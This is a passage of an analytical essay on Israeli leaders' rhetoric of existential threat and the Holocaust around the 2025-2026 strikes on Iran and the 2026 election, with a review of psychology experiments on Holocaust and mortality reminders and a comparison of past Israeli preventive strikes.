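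Netanyahu gave his reasons in a longer Hebrew address, translated in PBS's *Read Netanyahu's full statement on Iran attacks* (2026). He still called the 2025 victory a "decisive blow", but said Iran was a "wounded predator" trying to recover. In recent months, he said, its rulers had been plotting to rebuild their nuclear and missile programs and bury them underground, out of Israel's reach. If Israel did not stop them now, they would become "invulnerable". He dismissed their negotiations with Washington as a way to gain time.

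This explanation is coherent, since Netanyahu had said in June 2025 that Israel would attack again if Iran tried to rebuild. By his account, he was keeping a promise. He was also arguing, as Begin had about the fuel for Osirak, that Israel had to act before it was too late. The attack was preventive by the usual definition, although Defense Minister Israel Katz called it "pre-emptive", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu speaks at JNS summit in Jerusalem*.

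Netanyahu's February 2026 address contained less evidence than the one that opened the June 2025 war. In June he had said how many bombs Iran's uranium could make and how soon it might have one. In February he gave neither figure, and the threat he described was mostly a plan. He conceded that every military action involves risk but said that the risk of not acting was "immeasurably greater". Nobody can weigh an immeasurable risk against the harm a war would do, so anyone who accepts the phrase has no reason to try.

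He also cited the regime's killing of thousands of its own citizens that January as proof of its murderous nature. The killings were good evidence of cruelty, but they did little to show that Iran's rulers would accept nuclear retaliation, because people who kill thousands of protesters to stay in power presumably want to survive.

Neither text mentions the Holocaust. In the longer one, two days before Purim, Netanyahu invoked the holiday's story, as he had before Congress in 2015. That story may have suited the occasion better than the Holocaust because it ends in a Jewish victory and because Netanyahu was also addressing ordinary Iranians, whom he called on to overthrow their government.

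### The promise kept

References to the Holocaust returned in April, after the main fighting. Because the ceasefire with Iran was so fragile, the state ceremony for Holocaust Remembrance Day was broadcast as a recording on the evening of 13 April. JNS's *‘Operation Roaring Lion’ thwarted Iran’s plans for nuclear Holocaust* (2026) reports that Netanyahu said the Iranian nuclear and military sites at Natanz, Fordow, Isfahan and Parchin might have been remembered in infamy "just like Auschwitz, Treblinka, Majdanek and Sobibor" if Israel and the United States had not acted. According to Ynetnews' *Netanyahu at Yad Vashem ceremony*, he recalled promising that there would be no second Holocaust and added, "This year we made good on that promise."

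A week later he told the families of fallen soldiers that Iran had "planned another Holocaust" (Weiss, 2026, *‘Another Holocaust’*). Like Begin after Osirak, he was explaining a decision already made, not asking these audiences of survivors and bereaved families for approval. He was also telling grieving parents what their children's deaths had prevented, which makes the claim painful for anyone to dispute.

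The death camps are infamous for what happened in them, but Netanyahu was comparing them to places where something might have begun if Iran had built a bomb and then used it. Nobody can check such a claim, because the war removed the chance to find out whether Iran would have done so.

Another part of the speech fits poorly with the comparison. Netanyahu said that the Jews of the Holocaust had been like "an abused animal crying in agony", whereas Israel was now at the peak of its power and anyone who sought to destroy it would bring unimaginable destruction on himself. This describes deterrence, and if Iran's leaders believed it, they had a strong reason never to use a bomb. But in a speech on 21 June, Netanyahu said that without the two wars Iran would have had atomic bombs, and that "they would have used them", The Jerusalem Post reported.

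### The June agreement

In mid-June the United States and Iran announced an initial agreement in which Israel appeared to have had no say. All Israel News' *PM Netanyahu touts achievements against Iran while distancing himself from US-Iran deal* (2026) reports that about two weeks earlier Netanyahu had halted a large wave of air strikes because Trump's administration did not want to endanger the talks, which the air force commander confirmed. Newsday (2026) reported that Israelis of every political camp called the agreement a disaster and blamed Netanyahu.

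Netanyahu responded to the US-Iran deal at a press conference on 15 June, before he had seen the details. He said Israel had "fended off an immediate threat of annihilation" and that Iran would not get nuclear weapons with or without an agreement. Iran International's *US-Iran deal won't limit Israel's freedom of action, Netanyahu says* (2026) reports that he denied ever having made overthrowing the regime a goal. He said the goal had been to remove an existential nuclear threat, "and we did that".

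The denial was narrowly fair, since in February he had spoken only of creating conditions in which Iranians could overthrow their rulers. But he had also said then that the existential threat came from the regime, which had survived and had just reached an agreement with Washington. He could call the threat removed only by returning to his 2025 definition, in which the threat was the weapons. Even then he conceded that the struggle was "not over and done".

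In 2015 Netanyahu went to Congress to oppose Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran. In 2026 he said of Trump's agreement that "this is his decision, and he is leading it." The terms may have been better than Obama's, but Netanyahu had not read them. He could hardly tell Israelis that they still faced annihilation without also saying that Trump, his closest ally, had agreed to leave the threat in place.

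The opposition attacked Netanyahu's record but did not deny that Iran was dangerous. Gadi Eisenkot, who had been chief of staff when Israel acknowledged the Syrian raid in 2018 and now led the centrist Yashar party, said that Netanyahu had failed to achieve the war's aims. He added that Iran would remain "a bitter enemy" and that Israel would keep acting against it. Naftali Bennett, a former prime minister, objected to Netanyahu's promise that Iran would have no bomb while he was in office, saying it implied that Israel would be destroyed the moment Netanyahu left.

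Yair Golan, a former deputy chief of staff who led the left-wing Democrats, used the same language, saying that defeating Netanyahu was "an existential security imperative" (The National, 2026). By then both sides of Israeli politics were using the word "existential" about the election.

### Twelve days in October

Netanyahu opened his party's campaign on 17 September by saying that Iran had been about to make atomic bombs, and that if Israel had not acted in time there might be no State of Israel. Ynet checked the claim and found that for most of the year, Netanyahu and the defense establishment had said that Iran had a significant amount of enriched uranium but had not finished turning it into an explosive device. A source who had seen the intelligence called the new version "hysterical nonsense" and said, "There was no bomb." That statement does not refute the claim that Iran was about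 to make one. But Ynet also quotes Netanyahu as describing the bombs as "in their hands", and there was no support for that claim.

On 13 October he appeared on Channel 14, a television station friendly to him. Kikar HaShabbat (2026), an ultra-Orthodox news site, reported that he was very worried about the election and thought it was tied. He complained that other channels were hiding the scale of the victory over Iran and not telling viewers that "we eliminated the nuclear program".

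Within a week, in a video on 20 October that Kikar HaShabbat transcribed, Netanyahu said that Iran was now trying to renew its nuclear program. He said Trump would join an operation to end the threat "once and for all" only with him, "and that depends on you". He blamed the change on Mojtaba Khamenei, who had succeeded his father as supreme leader, saying Khamenei had "released the safety catch". Trump endorsed Netanyahu and warned that under any other Israeli leader America would have to deal with Iran by itself, which he was not inclined to do.

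On 22 October Netanyahu told Israel National News that toppling Iran's regime was the only acceptable solution and that he had instructed the Mossad and the army accordingly. In June he had denied that this was ever a goal of the war. "90% of the work is done," he said, and 10% remained. He said Eisenkot believed Israel could live with a nuclear Iran, and replied, "We will die with a nuclear Iran." The charge was odd, because in 2018 Eisenkot had presented the bombing of Syria's reactor as a message to future enemies.

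On Sunday 25 October, two days before the vote and twelve days after the Channel 14 interview, Netanyahu posted an AI-generated picture of a nuclear explosion over Tel Aviv, along with a text by Yuval Bloomberg, a right-wing commentator known for a book against the Oslo accords. English versions of the text vary. In the translation in *Netanyahu posts image of atomic bomb over Tel Aviv* (Azulay, 2026), Bloomberg wrote that Israel faced "a real and tangible existential threat", and that if Iran obtained nuclear weapons, "nothing else will matter anymore". The passages quoted in the English reports do not mention the Holocaust, which Netanyahu had invoked often in April.

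Bloomberg listed the subjects Israelis had been arguing about: Qatar, the ultra-Orthodox, conscription, "warnings", and Urich, the surname of an aide to Netanyahu. He called them "one giant smokescreen" that hid the only important issue. He asked who would care about such controversies if two atomic bombs fell on central Israel. i24NEWS's *'Israel is in existential danger,' Netanyahu shares AI image of nuclear blast* (2026) adds that, according to the text, Israel had "another two years of Trump" to finish the work in Iran and could not have a prime minister who was unable to phone Trump. This deadline was based on the American political calendar, not on the progress of Iranian engineers.

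Most talk of annihilation only implies that other matters are minor. Bloomberg said so outright, and several of the matters he dismissed were ones that hurt Netanyahu. His argument has some force, because two bombs on Tel Aviv would be worse than any scandal. But a voter also has to ask how much a vote would change. Someone who fears an Iranian bomb far more than a bad conscription policy can still sensibly vote on conscription if they think Eisenkot and Netanyahu would be about equally likely to stop the bomb but would run conscription very differently.

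Eisenkot replied, "Netanyahu, you're in a hysteria." He called the post "the same old method of lies and scare tactics" and accused Netanyahu of threatening Israelis with mass destruction after failing to achieve the aims of the war. He said Netanyahu had gone from promising total victory to promising not to surrender. Golan asked for someone to keep the prime minister away from social media. "The man and those around him have lost it," he wrote, in the version in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election* (2026), and he promised that voters would replace "those spreading panic".

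Critics had already accused Netanyahu of wanting to renew the war to influence or delay the election, which he denied. Zamir reportedly said in a private meeting that he saw no operational need to strike Iran before the vote. In February, Zamir had called Iran's capabilities an existential threat and led the army against them, but he could still believe in that threat without considering a new strike urgent.

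### The result

Netanyahu's bloc won 53 of the 120 seats in parliament, Eisenkot's won 48, and the Arab parties won 19, according to Ynet. No bloc had the 61 needed for a majority. On 8 November, President Isaac Herzog gave Eisenkot the first chance to form a government, with 28 days to do it.

On 6 December, Eisenkot's deadline to form a government, Netanyahu was still prime minister because, under Israeli practice, he stays until parliament approves a replacement. Eisenkot's bloc had fallen to 47 seats after a defection, and he was still negotiating with an ultra-Orthodox party and Arab parties, according to The New Indian Express' *Eisenkot has until midnight to form a new Israeli government, unseat Netanyahu* (2026). He could ask for another 14 days. Lubell's *Israel's Eisenkot faces deadline in bid to end Netanyahu era* (2026) reported that if Eisenkot could not assemble a broad coalition,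 he planned to try a minority government and then call new elections.

The election result does not show whether the picture of Tel Aviv helped Netanyahu, because without the post his bloc might have won 50 seats, or 56. The appeal may have failed, since the outgoing coalition lost its majority, but it may also have worked, since Netanyahu's Likud still finished as the largest party, with 27 seats to Yashar's 21, after early exit polls had pointed to a clear opposition victory.

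Too much else happened at the same time to isolate the warning's effect on voters. Trump's endorsement came in the same days, and voters were also judging three years of war, the failure of 7 October and the fight over conscription. Netanyahu also told right-wing Israelis that voting for a small party might remove him from power. The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu vs Gadi Eisenkot* (2026) concludes that this appeal helped Likud far more than its partners, so some of Likud's seats may have come from its own allies. To measure the warning's effect, researchers would have had to question the same voters before and after they saw it, or show it to some voters and not others, as experimenters have done with reminders of the Holocaust.

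### When is an existential threat over?

Netanyahu's defenders can say that he did not contradict himself, because a threat can be removed and later return. Iran's nuclear program consists of people, materials and buildings, and Iran can replace much of what it loses. Israel said that it killed 12 leading scientists in 2025 and another eight in 2026, so the first war had evidently not killed everyone important to the program. Even in the post of 25 October, Bloomberg wrote only of what would follow *if* Iran obtained nuclear weapons.

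On this reading Netanyahu's mistake was to exaggerate his victories. The exaggeration matters because the value of a strike depends on how long its effect lasts. If p and q are small yearly chances of catastrophe and the strike works for d years, the condition for a worthwhile strike changes from (p − q) × L > C to (p − q) × L × d > C. With the other numbers equal, a strike that works for thirty years does 45 times as much good as one that works for eight months. The effect of the 2025 war would probably have lasted longer than eight months, since by Netanyahu's own account Iran was still only planning to rebuild when he attacked again. But ministers who expect a victory to last for generations will accept much heavier losses than if they expected to fight again.

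The possibility of rebuilding the program explains the October timing less well. For both of Netanyahu's statements to be accurate, something important had to happen in Iran, or Israel had to discover it, between 13 and 20 October. The Jerusalem Post mentions "new findings" in its account of the post but does not describe them. Mojtaba Khamenei may have let work on a bomb resume in those days. But each statement also suited Netanyahu's needs when he made it. In June and on Channel 14, he was defending his record and said the threat was gone. In the last week of the campaign, he needed to give people a reason to keep him in office.

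He could move between the two positions because nobody had agreed on what would count as the end of the threat. He could declare success after each round of bombing when he meant the weapons, but the threat remained when he meant the regime. He told Israel National News that only the fall of the regime would end it, which is at least a clear test. But by that test he was wrong every time he said that Israel had removed the existential threat from Iran. The test is also a poor measure of nuclear danger, since a hostile government may have no means of building a bomb, and a new government could inherit the uranium and the scientists.

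A better test is whether Iran would need more time to produce a usable weapon after an order than its enemies would need to notice and stop it. While that is true, a government could reasonably say that it had removed the immediate threat. The threat would return if Iran shortened the time it needed, for example by hiding enriched uranium near a working laboratory, or lengthened the time needed to stop it by moving its plants deeper underground. Netanyahu's argument in February was essentially about how long it would take to stop Iran.

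It is hard to estimate how long Israel would take to notice that Iran had started building a weapon. Before the 2025 war, American agencies reportedly estimated that Iran would need three to six months to build a simple device, which would be ample time if Israel could count on noticing within a few weeks. After 7 October, many Israeli officials no longer trusted themselves to notice at all. If there is no limit on how long detection could take, Israel can never be sure of noticing in time, and no amount of bombing will change that. Only inspectors inside Iran could make detection reliably fast enough, so by this measure an agreement that admitted them might do more to end the threat than another air campaign.

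Iran could pass the test and still be dangerous, or fail it without Israel being about to be destroyed. Iran's leaders would still have to decide to use the weapon, which no inspector can measure. A government calling the danger existential would have to argue separately that they would use it.

Netanyahu came close to setting a test himself in 2012, when he drew a red line at the United Nations at a specific amount of enriched uranium. He announced it in advance, inspectors could measure it, and he could have been wrong about whether Iran would cross it. Such a line has a drawback, because an enemy learns from it how far he can safely go. In 2025 and 2026 Netanyahu drew no comparable line for the end of the threat, and he remained the person who announced when it was over.

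## What experiments show about Holocaust reminders and support for force

Psychologists test whether Holocaust reminders change political opinions by giving a short reminder, or "prime", to randomly chosen participants and then asking everyone the same questions. With random assignment, a difference between the groups that is too large to be a coincidence probably comes from the prime. An ordinary poll cannot isolate the cause, since Israelis who often think about the Holocaust may favor force for unrelated reasons. The first experiments suggested that reminders make people more militant, but a much larger test mostly found no effect.

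### Four studies of Israeli Jews

Canetti, Hirschberger and colleagues (2018), in *Collective Trauma From the Lab to the Real World*, tested the link between Holocaust reminders and support for force most directly. In their first two studies, with 57 and 61 participants, Holocaust primes raised support for aggressive policies against a current adversary and lowered support for political compromise.

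The researchers attributed both changes to identification with Zionist ideology, the belief that Jews need a state of their own. In their account, the prime strengthened this identification, and people who identified more strongly were more militant. This fits Lustick's idea of the Holocaust as a Zionist proof-text. But the evidence that identification with Zionism caused the changes is weaker than the evidence that the prime did, because the researchers randomly assigned only the prime. Committed Zionists may favor force for reasons the prime did not affect.

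The effects appeared only when the researchers framed the Holocaust as a Jewish catastrophe (the exclusive framing), not as part of a wider human experience (the inclusive framing). One plausible explanation is that the exclusive framing makes people ask who will protect the Jews next time, and the Zionist answer is a strong Israel, whereas the inclusive framing does not make that answer obvious.

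In the third study, conducted outside the laboratory, Canetti and Hirschberger's team studied 152 people around Holocaust Remembrance Day and found the same link between exposure to the Holocaust, identification with Zionism and militancy. The fourth was a nationally representative survey of 867 people. Holocaust survivors and their descendants reacted to current political violence with a stronger sense of existential threat, which was associated with militancy and opposition to compromise. Because family history can't be randomly assigned, other differences between these families and the rest of the country could explain the survey's results.

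The two laboratory studies were very small. Even with 57 people split into just two groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which is close to what psychologists conventionally call large. Studies this small miss most modest effects, and the effects they do detect tend to look larger than they are. The small groups also make the contrast between the two framings less certain, because a real effect can easily show up in one condition and not the other by chance.

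### Exclusive and inclusive memory

Other research gives some reason to think the framing matters. In 2008 the psychologists Michael Wohl and Nyla Branscombe reported that Canadian Jews who had been reminded of the Holocaust felt less collective guilt about Jewish actions that harmed Palestinians. Guilt might be one of the things that hold people back from supporting a war, although feeling less guilt does not mean wanting one.

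Schori-Eyal, Klar and colleagues, in *The Shadows of the Past*, distinguished two outlooks people can take from a history of persecution: a sense that their group is a perpetual victim, and a fear of becoming victimizers themselves. In Northern Ireland, people with the first outlook supported forgiveness and reconciliation less, and people with the second supported them more.

The same researchers ran an experiment on how accurately people remember harm. Participants who feared victimizing others remembered harm more accurately, whichever side the victims belonged to. Those with a sense of perpetual victimhood remembered it less accurately, but only when the victims were Palestinians. If ministers share this tendency, they may underestimate how much a strike would harm people on the other side.

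These two outlooks resemble two of Lustick's constructions, the template for Jewish life and the human rights object lesson. Israelis still argue for both. In 2018, Holocaust survivors wrote a public letter opposing a plan to deport African asylum seekers. *Historical analogies under dispute* used a survey experiment to examine how Israeli Jews responded when those asylum seekers were compared to Jews during the Holocaust.

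Ariely (2018), in *The burden of history(?)*, also tested how the two lessons affect attitudes toward asylum seekers, in three survey experiments in Israel. A text that drew a particularly Jewish lesson from the Holocaust did not make readers more exclusionist, while a text with a universal lesson made their attitudes less negative. Canetti and Hirschberger's team had found the opposite pattern, in which the exclusive framing had an effect and the inclusive one did not. The results may differ because asylum seekers are not military adversaries. Both sets of results are at least consistent with the exclusive lesson leaving people more hardline than the inclusive one.

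The largest summary of this research, Kljajic, Shelef and vanderWilden's *Collective Victimhood Beliefs and Conflict-Related Attitudes* (2025), supports the distinction. It combined 745 estimates from 103 articles on conflicts around the world. People who saw their group's suffering in exclusive terms tended to be more hawkish and more attached to their own group, while those who saw it in inclusive terms were generally more open to reconciliation.

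Experiments consistently produced smaller estimates than surveys did. One likely reason is that people who already favor a hard line also have a motive to dwell on what enemies have done to their people. Survey correlations between victimhood and hawkishness include this reverse influence, but experimental estimates do not, so the smaller figures are probably closer to the actual effect of a reminder.

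### Reminders of death and an attack on Iran

In a separate set of experiments, researchers remind participants of their own death. The experiments are based on terror management theory, which holds that people control their fear of dying by clinging to beliefs and groups that will outlast them. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend their group more fiercely. In one early study, thoughts of death increased support among both American and Iranian students for extreme actions, ranging from suicide bombings to military raids likely to kill civilians, according to UCCS's *Thoughts of Death Increase Support for Extreme Actions*.

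Hirschberger, Pyszczynski and Ein-Dor (2015), in *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?*, applied the theory to an Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear program. In experiments they published in 2009, death reminders raised Israelis' support for striking Iran if they also read a speech in which Iranian leaders called for Israel's destruction, but not if they read more conciliatory Iranian remarks. Death reminders lowered support for violence when it seemed avoidable and retaliation seemed likely.

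In the first of their 2015 experiments, which concerned Gaza, the researchers asked 209 Israeli students to write about their own death or, in the control group, about severe pain. After a word puzzle, everyone read about a missile attack on the Israeli town of Sderot. Half read that it had killed many people, and half that it had only damaged buildings.

The students then rated two kinds of argument for attacking Gaza. Some were about justice, for example that a strike would make the Palestinians pay for their crimes. Others were about usefulness, for example that it would reduce missile fire. Among students who had read about the deadly attack, the death reminder raised agreement with the arguments about justice by 0.67 standard deviations. It had no such effect among those who had read about damaged buildings. The reminder did not change how useful either group thought a strike would be.

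In the second experiment, 112 students rated statements about Iran, such as "The IDF should strike Iran's nuclear facilities" (the IDF is the Israeli army). Another statement proposed a nuclear attack. The researchers called a strike on Iran "preemptive", though it would have been preventive.

The death reminder did not make students more willing to attack Iran. Students who had thought about death were 0.16 standard deviations less willing than the other group, a difference well within what chance would produce. With so few participants, the result is compatible with anything from a fall in willingness of about half a standard deviation to a rise of about a fifth.

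The researchers nonetheless found an indirect path. The death reminder made students describe themselves as more concerned with justice, and students more concerned with justice were more willing to attack. Multiplying the two steps gives an increase in willingness of about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Apart from this path, the reminder reduced willingness to attack by an estimated third of a point or so, though that too could have been chance. The indirect path has the same weakness as the one through Zionism, because the researchers did not randomly assign students to care about justice.

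Hirschberger and his coauthors conclude that fear of death often fuels conflict by making people want justice, whether or not violence works. The Gaza experiment supports this better than the Iran experiment. The researchers think the students held back over Iran because they expected devastating retaliation, and because thinking about death also makes people want to protect themselves. The army commanders who resisted an attack on Iran from 2010 to 2012 had similar worries about retaliation.

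The political scientist Doreen Horschig (2021) used survey experiments in Israel and the United States to examine when people will endorse an even more extreme measure, a preemptive nuclear strike. Inkstick's *Israel and the Nuclear Norm* describes the Israeli experiment, in which people reminded of their own mortality were more likely to support a nuclear strike on a foreign country. This finding conflicts with the 2015 result for Iran, or at least shows that the effect depends heavily on what people are asked to imagine.

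There is also reason to doubt the basic effect of death reminders. Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019), in *Are we truly special and unique?*, used 128 volunteers to repeat a well-known experiment in which people who had thought about death responded more favorably to an essay describing humans as distinct from animals. They found no evidence of this effect. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, then reported a set of failed replications. Some meta-analyses favor the theory, but combining published studies does not help much if journals have mostly published the successes. None of the failed replications involved a war, so they do not refute the Israeli experiments, but they do make a surprising result from a single group of students harder to trust.

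Thinking about one's own death may also be a poor substitute for thinking about the Holocaust. Hirschberger, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2016) separated four fears: personal death, the physical annihilation of one's people, the loss of their identity, and a preoccupation with their past suffering. They tested which of these connected hawkish politics with support for hardline policies. Past suffering did in a sample of 170, and fear of annihilation also played a part in a sample of 503 at a time of conflict. Fear of personal death had no significant role after controlling for the other three. These findings are correlational, but they suggest that most of the death experiments do not evoke the collective fears political leaders appeal to.

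### Twelve surveys around Remembrance Day

Holocaust Remembrance Day reminds Israel's whole population of the Holocaust every year. Shelef and vanderWilden (2025), in *Re-evaluating the Impact of Collective Victimhood on Conflict Attitudes*, found 12 national surveys between 1979 and 2021 that happened to include interviews both before and after the day, so people interviewed shortly before it could serve as a comparison group for those interviewed after. The reminder was also more realistic than a laboratory one, since the state organizes the commemorations and chooses their message.

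The surveys yielded 192 estimates of the day's effect on hawkishness, the wish to exclude outsiders, and solidarity among Israelis. Of these, 90% showed no statistically significant effect. About 19 were significant, while chance alone would produce about 10 at the usual threshold. The excess is weak evidence of an effect because estimates from the same survey are not independent. Shelef and vanderWilden also ran a survey experiment and followed a panel of respondents, and again found no effect.

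This result is hard to reconcile with the field study of 152 people around the same holiday. The national surveys deserve more weight, since they cover four decades and many more questions. But they test only whether one more reminder changes people's views. The Holocaust is so present in Israeli life that people interviewed the week before Remembrance Day already had it in mind. A lifetime of commemoration could have made the whole population more hawkish, and comparing one week with the next would not detect that.

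In *The Holocaust, the Socialization of Victimhood and Outgroup Political Attitudes in Israel*, Wayne, Damann and Fachter (2025) looked for that longer influence. They surveyed 2,000 Jewish Israelis, half of them direct descendants of survivors, and analyzed 98 state-approved textbooks. A family history of persecution made little difference to people's attitudes toward other groups. The belief that Jews and Israelis have been victims throughout history was common in all kinds of families, and it predicted intolerance better than family history did. This suggests that Israelis absorb the belief more from schools and public life than from their grandparents, though here too intolerant people may be more inclined to believe it.

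The result seems to contradict the 2018 survey, in which survivors and their descendants did differ from other respondents. They may differ in how much they fear but not in how they regard other groups. *Transmitting the sum of all fears*, a study of 106 people, found that survivors' children were more preoccupied than others with the Iranian nuclear threat. People can be preoccupied with Iran and still oppose bombing it, as Meir Dagan did.

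Attitudes may have changed since the massacre of 7 October 2023, which came after the last of the 12 surveys. *The Bible, the Holocaust, and eliminatory stands among Israelis* reports a March 2025 survey of 1,005 Jewish Israelis about extreme measures against Palestinians. It examined both the Bible and the memory of victimhood, and the strongest predictor of support for these measures was how central the Bible was to a person's identity. This suggests that the Holocaust does not explain all Israeli militancy.

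### When vigilance is reasonable

Even if reminders make people more willing to use force, that willingness is not necessarily a mistake. Hirschberger (2018), in *Collective Trauma and the Social Construction of Meaning*, argues that remembering a catastrophe can help a group survive the next one. He compares two tsunamis. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami killed up to 90% of the people in some places. One of similar size struck Papua New Guinea in 1930 and killed less than 1%, because people knew from an old tradition to run for the hills when the sea drew back.

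Hirschberger extends the argument to human enemies. A group that mistakes harmless criticism for hatred suffers some harm, but a group that fails to recognize real hatred may suffer far more, so it makes sense to err on the side of suspicion. This reasoning underlies a low threshold probability and does not require anyone to be irrational. He thinks that, besides helping to keep a group safe, the memory of a shared catastrophe connects the living with past and future generations and gives their membership in the group a purpose, which helps explain why they hold on to painful memories.

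That sense of connection can make force easier to accept. Hirschberger describes studies of Israelis, Palestinians and Swedes in which people who thought of their nation as including its past and future members were more tolerant of casualties on their own side when they considered the losses necessary. A leader who says a war will protect future generations appeals to the same idea.

Hirschberger also describes how vigilance can lead to unnecessary wars. A group that believes it stands alone and cannot risk a single error will treat every threat as existential and respond swiftly and powerfully. He points out that former enemies can change, unlike tsunamis, which always behave the same way.

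The tsunami comparison has two further limits when applied to preventive strikes. Running uphill from a wave that never comes does little harm, so people can tolerate many false alarms, but a mistaken air war kills people. Running also has no effect on the wave, whereas an enemy reacts to the precautions he sees. The Belfer Center's *Israel-Iran Conflict* reports on a survey of Iranian citizens before and during the April 2024 confrontation with Israel. Strong support for acquiring nuclear weapons rose significantly, mainly because people worried about security and wanted a deterrent. Iranian citizens do not decide whether to build a bomb, but if their leaders reacted the same way, Israeli vigilance would have increased the danger it was meant to guard against.

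### Students and cabinet ministers

The people in these experiments were very different from the people who decide on air strikes. In the 2015 experiment on Iran, 87 of the 112 participants were women, the median age was 23, and all took part for course credit. They answered minutes after the reminder, and their answers had no consequences. Begin's ministers argued about Osirak for months, heard from intelligence chiefs, and knew that pilots might die.

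Leaders also usually give the reminders rather than receive them. An experiment can show how an audience reacts to a Holocaust comparison, but it reveals little about a prime minister who has thought in those terms since childhood. Markiewicz and Sharvit's *When Victimhood Goes to War?* examines how Israel's political leaders spoke during the 1973 war and a 2012 operation in Gaza, and argues that their use of victimhood depends on the circumstances. If leaders invoke the Holocaust mainly when they already want to act, the language and the use of force will appear together whether or not one causes the other.

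A small effect on the public could still matter when opinion is closely divided. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation would have raised support for attacking Iran in the April 2006 poll from 37% to about 45%. The 2015 experiment was too small to rule out a rise of that size. But the raids of 1981 and 2007 were secret, so voters had no say in them.

Hirschberger and his coauthors recount a result from their other work that may be the most relevant to a cabinet. They asked some Palestinian citizens of Israel to think about the justice of the Palestinian cause and others to think about the advantages and disadvantages of escalating the conflict. After being reminded of death, those thinking about justice became more supportive of violence against Israel, while those weighing escalation became less supportive. Ministers who hear the army chief estimate how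 many rockets will fall on their cities are in roughly the same position as the group weighing escalation, provided that the prime minister lets him speak and they take his estimate seriously.

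## What the cases show about debate and the bar for force

Israeli leaders spoke of annihilation before some attacks and mainly after others. For several years they spoke of it without attacking at all.

| Case | Public language | Private language | Timing of the language | Dissent | Outside constraint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | "Another Holocaust", Zyklon B | Danger to Israeli children; Holocaust memory, by one minister's account | Strongest after the raid | Six ministers in the October 1980 vote; heads of the Mossad and military intelligence | Washington preferred diplomacy, then went quiet | Reactor destroyed; Iraq began a covert weapons program |
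| Lebanon, 1982 | PLO as Nazis, Beirut as Berlin | "The alternative is Treblinka" | Before the vote and during the siege | Up to seven ministers beforehand; a brigade commander; protests | Reagan asked for restraint and later got a bombardment stopped | PLO left Beirut; Israeli troops stayed in Lebanon until 2000 |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | None until 2018 | Existential threat, "doomsday scenario" | Before the vote | Barak, on the plan and the timing | Bush declined to bomb but did not object | Reactor destroyed; no retaliation |
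| Iran, 2009–2015 | 1938, Wannsee, Auschwitz | A bomb would be worse than Iranian retaliation | Throughout | Army and intelligence chiefs; some ministers | Obama refused support | No strike; 2015 agreement |
| Iran, June 2025 | "Nuclear Holocaust" | Little known | Public speech on the day of the attack, seven months after the order | Little known inside the government | Trump asked for delay, then joined | Sites damaged; enriched uranium unaccounted for |
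| Iran, 2026 | Existential threat, then Auschwitz | Little known | Holocaust comparisons after the main fighting | Little known inside the government | United States fought too, then halted Israeli strikes | Regime survived; Netanyahu said the threat was gone, then that it was back |

Public language is a poor guide to whether Israel would attack. Olmert bombed a reactor without publicly mentioning Israel's survival, while Netanyahu compared Iran to Nazi Germany for years without bombing it. Private warnings of catastrophe don't explain why Israel attacked in some cases and not others, because someone gave them in every case for which participants have left good accounts, including those in which Israel held back.

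Israel attacked or came close to attacking in all six cases, so the sample leaves out the programs it never seriously threatened. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, gives Algeria as an example. Algeria may have wanted nuclear weapons and was slow even to consider normal relations with Israel. Fuhrmann thinks Israel left Algeria's nuclear plants alone partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

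Israel's need for American help fits the outcomes better than anything its leaders said. In 1981 and 2007 Israel could destroy the targets alone, since Iraq and Syria each had one main facility. Fuhrmann lists six sites that an attacker would probably have had to destroy in Iran, and in 2012 Israel could not count on American help. In 2025 the United States joined after eight days, and INSS describes the 2026 war as the first in which Israel has fought as an active partner in a coalition with the United States. Israel invaded Lebanon despite Reagan's request for restraint, and it needed no American forces to do so.

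Between 2010 and 2012, dissent at home and pressure from Washington reinforced each other. *Israel's Security Nexus as Strategic Restraint*, which draws on interviews with senior Israeli officials, argues that retired security chiefs used the foreign press to turn opinion against an attack, and that this helped harden American opposition. Barak later complained of a "public scare campaign". Ran Segev, in *The Israel–Iran War*, writes that the army and the intelligence agencies prevailed and that Netanyahu chose not to ask the government for a decision.

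Barak denies that a chief of staff could have vetoed an attack, and says Ashkenazi would not confirm in 2010 that the army was capable of one. Ashkenazi says the army was ready but he warned that "attacking then would be a strategic mistake", according to The Independent's *Israel stepped back from brink of war with Iran in 2010*. If Barak is right, Israel held back that year because it lacked the means to attack, and the objections mattered less than those who raised them believe.

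### Does the language narrow debate?

People who say that talk of annihilation narrows debate may mean that dissent becomes risky, that compromise looks like appeasement, that other issues look trivial, or that everyone takes the enemy's intentions for granted. Each of these effects can happen without the others, and for each, one Israeli case supports the claim and another counts against it.

Peres's dissent hurt him in 1981, when Begin released the private letter in which Peres had opposed the raid. The public had just heard that the raid prevented a Holocaust. Netanyahu applied similar pressure in April 2012, when he said at a Holocaust memorial event that people who dismissed Iran's threats as exaggerated "have learned nothing from the Holocaust" (Makovsky and Holt-Ivry, 2012, *Command and Control*). By then, former heads of the Mossad were among those questioning how serious the threat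 was.

Yet the same period offers the best evidence that dissent survived. The heads of the army, the Mossad and the Shin Bet, who had all opposed an attack, left their posts in the first half of 2011. The Forward's *Israeli Brass Astir Amid Pressure for Iran Strike* summarizes an Israeli columnist's report that their successors opposed it too, as did the new head of military intelligence. Netanyahu had family ties to Tamir Pardo, the new Mossad chief, and had reason to expect him to be a loyal hawk. But according to Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Netanyahu vs. the Generals*, Pardo vehemently opposed bombing Iran whenever Netanyahu raised it in secret meetings, and enraged him by denying that the threat was existential. The Forward's *Israel and Iran* reported that three former chiefs of staff also publicly denied that it was existential.

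The interviews in *Israel's Security Nexus as Strategic Restraint* suggest that senior officers found Netanyahu's Holocaust references rather crude. Some officers still resented Dagan for taking a secret argument to the press, and one senior officer accused him of "washing Israel's dirty laundry in public".

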